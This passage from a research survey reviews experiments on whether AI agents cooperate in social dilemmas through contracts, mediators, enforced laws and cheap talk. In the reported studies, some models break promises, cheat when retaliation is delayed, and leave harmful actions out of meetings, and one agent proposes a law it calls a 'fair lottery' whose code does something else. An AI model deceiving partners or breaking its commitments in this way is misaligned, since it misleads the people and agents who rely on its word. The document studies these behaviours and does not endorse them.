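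A payment of just over 18 cents would be enough to deter cheating. The full 27 cents also ensures that a player who holds back loses nothing if the other cheats, and so doesn't need to trust them.

The contract works only if someone can see what each player took, and players in the standard token game cannot. The payment must also be large and certain enough to cancel the gain from taking more. The rarely enforced quota in the Colombian firewood game did not meet this condition.

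### Contracts between reinforcement learners

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, gave reinforcement learners contracts of this kind. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If they all accept, the program moves reward between them whenever the contract's conditions apply. Agents can still choose any action, but they cannot avoid the transfers it triggers.

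Contracts can change a game's Nash equilibria because agents commit to the payments before they act. An earlier method, called gifting, let agents give some of their reward to others during the game, but it cannot change the equilibria because nothing commits an agent to give.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can observe everything and choose from a rich enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total reward. (A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody relies on a threat they would not want to carry out.) The proof does not guarantee that the agents share that reward fairly. In the two-player example, the proposer could demand an 18-cent payment for signing. The other player would then earn 144 cents, the same as without a contract, and the proposer would earn 180. Letting several agents make proposals, which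 might seem fairer, breaks the guarantee because an agent may use one contract to improve its bargaining position before the next proposal. A designer can instead limit the size of the payments, though this may reduce the total reward.

The experiments included Harvest, the game in which apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. Under the contract, an agent paid a fee for every apple it took that had fewer than four others nearby, and the other agents split the fee equally. The agents could negotiate only the size of the fee, from 0 to 10 times the value of an apple.

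Agents found it hard to judge a contract before they knew how everyone would behave under it, so Christoffersen and colleagues trained them in two phases. In the first, the researchers imposed random contracts so that the agents learned to play under any of them. In the second, they froze that behaviour while the agents learned which contracts to propose and accept. In groups of four and eight, these agents collected more apples than selfish learners without contracts, and at least as many as a single program that chose every agent's moves to maximise the group's total. In groups of two, the selfish learners did best, because the grid was so wide that the two agents rarely got in each other's way.

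The researchers wrote the most important part of the contract, a charge for apples taken from thin patches, and so defined overharvesting for the agents. The result shows that learners can use a good contract, but it doesn't show that they could have invented one.

### Four mechanisms, but no plain talk

Language models can write their own contract terms. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they write good ones, and compared contracts with three other ways of making cooperation rewarding. The researchers told each of six models to maximise its own points and matched them against one another in a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other's price.

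The four mechanisms worked as follows:

- **Repetition:** the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players changed partners every round but could see a partner's record. In one version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** each player could let a mediator, whose plan everyone knew, choose for them.
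- **Contracts:** players agreed on payments that depended on what each of them did.

A mediator can solve the two-player example without transferring any money. Suppose it puts in 18 tokens for each player if both delegate, and 24 for a player who delegates alone. If A delegates, B earns 162 cents by delegating too and at most 144 by not delegating.

Under mediation and contracts, every model first drafted a proposal. The models then voted and played under the winning proposal, though each could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract. The table shows average earnings on a scale from 0%, where everybody defects, to 100%, where everybody cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for reputation.

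| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. This is weak evidence about their character, because they were told to maximise their own points and defecting is the best way to do that in a single round. It does show that these models needed a reason to cooperate, and contracts and mediation provided one most reliably. Mediation worked less well than contracts, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when delegating would have earned them more points.

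Tewolde and colleagues did not test cheap talk, which is communication without binding commitments. They list it among the mechanisms that cannot resolve a social dilemma, because defection remains the dominant action after any conversation. That is the standard theory, but human volunteers regularly cooperate after talking. The study therefore leaves open whether conversation would have changed these models' behavior and how much better a contract is than a promise.

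Contracts also did not benefit all models equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the payoff from universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Unlike the single-proposer scheme Christoffersen and colleagues studied, their contract scheme still has an equilibrium in which everyone rejects the contract and defects. The models mostly avoided this equilibrium, and in most settings at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

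None of the four games has a stock that regrows. A contract for a lake would need terms that change with the number of fish. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, which a regrowing fishery can resemble, and contracts helped less in it than the other mechanisms did. Average earnings rose from 3.67 points without a mechanism to 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation and 4.79 with repetition, and came close to the maximum of 5 with either reputation mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did especially badly with contracts, perhaps because the extra terms confused them.

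### Promises against code

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what enforcement adds to a promise. Two copies of the same model cross a small board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. One player starts with almost only red chips and the other with almost only blue. Each can promise to pay for some of the other's later moves, but nothing enforces the promise.

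Across six models, players failed to honour an average of 32% of these promises, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. Not every failure was cheating, because a player may have run out of chips.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a judge model turned the deal into a short computer-readable list of squares, and the program transferred the chips automatically. Joint earnings rose from 77% of the maximum to 89%. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's earnings rose by 68%, while the stronger player's earnings did not change significantly.

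In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the negotiation at every move to decide whether the deal covered that move. On boards where both players needed help, this version did worse than no contract.

| Boards where each player needs the other | Both players finished |
|---|---|
| Non-binding promises only | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |
| Contract in code | 79% |

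The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 of the two each player needed. Players therefore still had to make further deals, and those with an ordinary-language contract made about half as many as those with a code contract. When they turned down a trade, they cited their contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with a code contract. Something similar could happen on a lake if agents treat a signed quota as final and stop adjusting it as the fish stock falls.

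The study covers 80 boards, and most models played each one only once under each contract. Its players trade in pairs, so a broken promise hurts one known partner rather than a group sharing a resource.

### Laws that the agents write

Rehm let agents pass laws that the simulation enforces, using the harsher version of GovSim where agents can starve. After fishing and talking, an agent can propose a law as a short Python program. The law can cap catches, move savings between agents, manage a common treasury or expel a member. The simulation first runs the program on a copy of the lake and returns any errors, which the proposer has two chances to fix. The agents then see a one-sentence summary and a preview of the effects. If a majority votes for the law, it runs automatically every round. If a law caps each catch at 10 units, for example, the program by default takes back everything above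 10, so the agreement no longer depends on agents keeping their word.

The comparison groups could only talk, so the difference between the two arms shows what law-making added.

| Lake | Talk only: lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved | Talk and laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 | 0% | 2.5% |

When fish were abundant, nine more groups out of 40 succeeded when they could make laws than when they could only talk. Rehm paired runs that used the same model and random seed. Only the law-making group succeeded in 12 pairs, and only the talking group in three (p = .035). After correction for all six such tests, the p-value rises to .211, well above the usual cut-off of .05. The gain was also uneven across models. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for much of it, rising from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from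 three to one. Laws probably help when fish are plentiful, but this result could be chance.

Part of any gain may also come from planning. Each request for a law repeated how the fish regrow and included a warning that the stock declines if agents catch too many, and the agent drafting the law had to choose a number for a cap. Earlier GovSim experiments found that giving agents the right number can be enough to save a lake. Rehm did not test laws that agents drafted and discussed but nobody enforced, so we cannot separate the effects of drafting from those of enforcement.

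### Why the vote failed under scarcity

The most depleted lake could feed only four of the five agents, so a group without savings had to expel someone or let someone starve. The agents saw this, and in the 40 runs on that lake they proposed 147 laws that could expel members and passed five of them.

The pattern held across all three lakes. Catch caps made up 47% of the 2,171 proposals, and 35% of the caps passed. Laws whose preview named someone to expel made up 17% of proposals, and 1.6% of those laws passed. On the most depleted lake, agents voted for such a law 6% of the time when it would expel them and 18% when it would spare them.

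Almost all these laws gave an impersonal rule for choosing who must leave, and the agent who wrote the law learned whom it selected only from the preview. Without extended reasoning, agents on that lake voted for their own law 66% of the time when it selected only others, and 19% of the time when it selected the agent who wrote it.

To test the effect of the ballot, Rehm took one law from a run and edited it into two versions. One expelled an agent immediately and named the victim in the preview, while the other expelled an agent in a later round and named nobody. Agents approved the immediate version on 8.3% of ballots and the delayed one on 54.7%. Two-thirds of the reasons they gave for their votes on the delayed law mentioned the expulsion, so they had not overlooked it. Delay mattered more than anonymity, since approval of the immediate version rose only to 15% when the preview showed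 that one agent would be expelled without naming it.

The vote was not the only obstacle, though. In one variant, a single agent could enact laws without a vote, so every expulsion law took effect. Only 15% of groups reached the end without anyone starving, a result that could be due to chance. These groups also enacted fewer laws than the voting groups. Of the 118 expulsion laws on that lake that named whom to expel, 91 would have removed two or more agents at once, although removing one would have been enough if the stock was still healthy. Some agents may have sought too many expulsions, or sought them only after the group had overfished.

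Extended reasoning and a starting treasury of 100 units each helped more. With extended reasoning, the models passed 30% of expulsion laws instead of 3%, and 27.5% of groups succeeded. With the starting treasury, 27.5% also succeeded, and in ten of those eleven runs all five agents stayed because the groups passed laws that shared out the reserve.

Only one law expelling more than one agent passed by majority vote on the most depleted lake without either change. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent wrote the law, which removed four of the five agents, including its author. Three of the four expelled agents voted for it, and the one remaining agent survived to the end. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. Voters saw only a summary and a preview, so they could bind themselves to a rule that did not work as described.

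## Do artificial agents lack what makes human talk work?

Fines and contracts work only if someone can see who overharvested and penalize them. When no one can, agents have to rely on plain talk, which works for people partly because most of them feel bound by what they say. The table lists the six explanations of why talk makes people cooperate, and what researchers have found when looking for something similar in artificial agents.

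| Explanation | Reinforcement learners | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Group identity | None, unless designers reward agents for the group's success | Hardly tested |
| Promises | Keep their word only if doing so pays | Some models nearly always do, others often don't, and instructions matter a lot |
| Social norm | None beyond what training rewards | Often follow what most of the group does |
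| Recognition | Can learn to tell partners apart, sometimes to exploit them | Respond to a partner's reputation, past moves and even facial expression |
| Understanding | Learn the game by trial and error | Small models often fail, newer ones mostly succeed |
| Expectations | Learned during training | React to others' moves, but some ignore how long the game will last |

Reinforcement learners are the simpler case because only reward guides them, but they can still learn that cheating leads to later losses. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites a comparison by Kasberger and colleagues of people and simple learning algorithms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The same economic factors, such as the chance of another round, governed cooperation in both, but the algorithms cooperated less than people when cooperating was risky.

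Agents that care only about payoffs need some continuing contact for talk to help. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) simulated populations of such agents. Non-binding messages could not sustain cooperation when any agent could meet any other, once and anonymously, but they could when the population's structure limited who met whom.

### The case against language models

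A sceptic can argue that nothing would make a language model keep a promise. People often keep promises even when nobody would find out if they broke them, because breaking them feels wrong. There is no good evidence that a model feels guilt. Copies of one model also have no faces or voices to tell them apart, and if their memory is erased after each game, they carry no reputation into the next.

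Experiments from 2025 seemed to support the sceptics, because models built to reason at length before answering cooperated less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a one-round public-goods game in which each of four players either keeps its money or gives it to a fund that is doubled and split equally. GPT-4o gave in 96 of 100 trials, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 gave in 20. Making GPT-4o work through 15 steps of reasoning cut its rate to 33%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave every time, but its reasoning version gave in 2 of 100 trials.

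Reasoning models also made other models less cooperative. In groups with two copies each of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, GPT-4o's cooperation rate started at 95% and o1's at 20%. After ten rounds, the group's rate had fallen below 50%. Groups of only o1 earned less than a fifth as much as groups of only GPT-4o.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern over 15 rounds. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round and could join an institution whose members rewarded or fined one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment the study was based on. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. The prompts set no goal, so an instruction to maximise earnings cannot explain the difference.

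### Is reasoning the cause?

Neither study let agents talk, so neither tested whether talk works on them. Keeping the money is also the most profitable choice in a single round. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model o1-preview in a repeated public-goods game with fines. None of the three cooperated in silence, and all coordinated perfectly once they had a cheap-talk channel. GPT-4o's cooperation rate was 0% in the silent version of this game but 96% in Li and Shirado's, which shows how much a model's behaviour depends on the rules and wording of the game.

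Even the 2025 results are mixed. In Li and Shirado's trials, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 99 times without extended reasoning and 93 times with it. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, o3-mini contributed 9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens as its reasoning setting rose from low to high. But its earnings fell with each increase, and at the highest setting it earned less than if nobody had contributed.

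The link between reasoning and cooperation is weaker still in later models. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* and found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its reasoning ability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%. Across successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's smallest models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. A developer's training choices therefore seem to matter more than reasoning.

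### Norms learned from human text

Language models learn from text in which people make promises, keep them and complain when others break them. They may therefore reproduce the norm of keeping one's word whether or not they feel anything.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested six models in a public-goods game. Each of five agents had 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed returned 0.32 tokens to each agent. Agents contributed at least one token 59% of the time in silence and 92% of the time when they could post public messages. The amounts rose too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave half its tokens in silence and all of them when agents could talk publicly. Private messages alone raised the rate only to 70%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less with them than in silence. Seyedin and colleagues think this is because public messages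 create norms that agents follow, whereas private ones allow side deals.

Alibaba's Qwen Plus was the exception. It contributed nothing without messages, and only 62% of the time with both public and private messages. But a single Qwen agent placed with four Claude agents contributed 99.5% of the time over 20 rounds, without any threat of punishment. When xAI's Grok 3, which also tended to contribute little, was added, both models' contributions gradually fell towards zero. This resembles human behaviour, since many people also contribute when others do. The percentages are rough because each condition had only five trials. For example, Gemini's contribution rate without messages was 96% in one experiment and 55.5% in another with the same rules.

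Whether models keep their promises also seems to depend on the rules. When Seyedin and colleagues let a manager punish workers anonymously, most models broke more promises, though GPT-4o's rate rose only from 0% to 2.4%. In the announcement experiments, the prompts told models to maximise their payout, and the models broke their word 56.6% of the time. A model may keep its promises by default but break them when an instruction conflicts with keeping them.

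The last round of a game can help show whether a player cooperates because of a norm or a calculation, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Its explanations mentioned fairness and mutual benefit, but Affonso notes that the model may simply not have applied backward induction.

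### Does the content of a message matter?

Messages might also help by making a model's choices more consistent. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds of a two-player game. In half of the games, both agents sent one non-binding sentence before each choice.

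Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. An agent choosing by coin toss would switch half the time, so the silent agents must have been alternating systematically. More than 90% of silent Qwen agents switched every round. They did this even in the harmony game, where cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does, so the alternation looks like a malfunction.

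Messages raised mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 42% to 72% of rounds. The table compares how often individual agents cooperated in that game and in the harmony game.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, silent | Prisoner's dilemma, messages | Harmony, silent | Harmony, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 91% | 50% | 94% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48% | 76% | 53% | 85% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70% | 80% | 86% | 86% |
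| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 82% | 93% | 94% |

Messages helped Qwen and Granite about as much in the harmony game, which offers no temptation to cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so most of their improvement probably has little to do with trust. Falcon and Gemma gained about 10 points in the prisoner's dilemma and almost nothing in the harmony game. Their gain may be a better estimate of how much talk helps models this small resist the temptation to cheat.

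To test whether the messages' content mattered, the researchers replayed decisions from earlier games. They changed only the text shown just before each choice and calculated how likely the model was to switch. In some versions, that text was four unrelated sentences, such as "The sky is blue." The table shows how many percentage points each text lowered the chance of switching, compared with no text. A negative number means the model was more likely to switch.

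| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated sentences, described as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| The same sentences, presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Qwen and Falcon became steadier after a real message from their partner, but also after sentences labelled as unrelated, which had more than half the effect of a real message on Qwen and the full effect on Falcon. When the same sentences appeared to come from the partner, all four models became less steady than with no text at all. The content of a partner's message therefore matters, at least compared with unrelated sentences from the same partner. Granite switched far less over whole games with messages, but its partner's latest message had no immediate benefit, so the effect probably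 built up over earlier rounds. These controls measured only steadiness, so they don't show whether unrelated text would also have made the models cooperate more.

The nonsense condition is also the closest equivalent to the human groups that chatted about something else before a dilemma. Those groups cooperated slightly more than silent ones, which supports a small role for group identity. The small models showed no such benefit, but four facts about the world are very different from a friendly conversation. Presenting the game as a team or social situation didn't reliably help either. All five cases in which messages clearly increased switching came from those versions.

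### Mistakes and strategy

A group of agents can fail because its members misunderstand the game rather than because they are selfish. In GovSim, models that were better at choosing a sustainable catch on their own also kept the fish stock from collapsing for longer. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined the private reasoning of agents that could help one another without losing anything themselves. GPT-4.1-mini almost never planned to withhold help, but its groups still did badly because it made mistakes. OpenAI's o3 often wrote about leverage and bargaining positions, although the task had no market. Talk that explains the task could help GPT-4.1-mini, but o3 would need a reason to share.

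Newer models are getting better at understanding a game's payoffs. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with the harmony game, where a player who understands the payoffs should always cooperate. Older models such as GPT-4o often failed to adjust their play, while the reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost every time. Among models like these, talk can help less by explaining the game than by changing what agents expect of one another.

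### Recognising partners and predicting them

De Melo and colleagues also tested how the older models judged a partner. Each model played 20 rounds against a program with a stated reputation and a face that reacted to every outcome. Cooperation averaged 59% with partners described as cooperative and 33% with those described as competitive. It averaged 55% with partners whose faces showed cooperative emotions and 44% with those showing competitive ones. These averages include people who had played the same game earlier. How the partner played had the largest effect. The reasoning models relied more heavily on the partner's reputation and moves, and less consistently on its face.

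Some models cooperate largely regardless of their partner. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared small open models with people whose partners changed during the game. People cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time. These models cooperate even without a lasting reputation, but a selfish partner could easily exploit them.

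A longer memory can also reduce cooperation. In one of the social dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when given one past round and 25% when given 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated at every history length. A longer record may give some models more reasons for distrust, much as each breach gives people a reason to be less optimistic.

Agents also need to learn about a breach soon enough to respond to it. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had two copies of GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, choosing a move every second. The agents sent no messages, and each saw the other's change of move after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds.

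The two agents cooperated most when there was no delay. Cooperation fell sharply with delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. With a moderate delay, agents could cheat for a while before the other responded, and some misread the lack of retaliation. One agent took it as a sign of "patience and willingness to maintain mutual cooperation", then cheated again.

Nishimoto and colleagues suggest that cooperation recovered at long delays because slow retaliation breaks up the cycle of cheating and revenge. The short games may have contributed. With a 20-second delay each way, at most one full exchange fits into a minute. Each agent also saw only the last 15 seconds of history, so it would no longer see its own earlier breach when the retaliation arrived. With ten trials per condition, the recovery may not hold up in longer games. But the drop at moderate delays is a warning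 for a shared fishery whose catches become public weeks later.

The study closest to a shared-resource dilemma found a modest benefit from talk. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) had five language-model players spend money to maintain a shared system while damaging events wore it down. Groups survived 81% of the time when they could hold a meeting each round and 71% when they could not. In the meetings, agents often discussed how much to spend but rarely mentioned the harmful actions some of them were taking.

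### When people talk to machines

Crandall and colleagues tested talk between people and algorithms in 2018, before chatbots could hold a conversation. Anwar and Georgalos report that pre-written messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, bringing it close to the level seen between two people.

Anwar and Georgalos ran a newer version with GPT-5.2 and 234 people at two British universities. Participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Those who faced the AI knew it was an AI. They cooperated 49% of the time without chat and 84% of the time if they could chat once before each game. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point more.

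The chat changed people's behavior much more than the AI's. The AI began by cooperating in almost every game, even when nobody could talk. Without chat, people learned this only by playing, and joint cooperation rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. With chat, they learned what to expect from one conversation at the start. When cooperation broke down, the person almost always cheated first.

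People who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person. Their most common strategy was tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move) against a person and unconditional cooperation against the AI, although so few players cheated that the two strategies are hard to tell apart. The comparison is imperfect because people had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but only 40 with each other, and most of the groups took part at different universities.

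Cooperating could also earn players more points, so the experiment doesn't show that people felt bound by promises to a machine. A player who cooperated throughout with a partner that did the same could expect 150 points per game, while one who cheated at once and faced permanent retaliation could expect 105. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues that removed this incentive by using games played only once. People expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, yet they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. In a mixed group sharing a resource, where nobody can see who overharvested, this weaker guilt could matter much more than it does between two players who see each other's moves.
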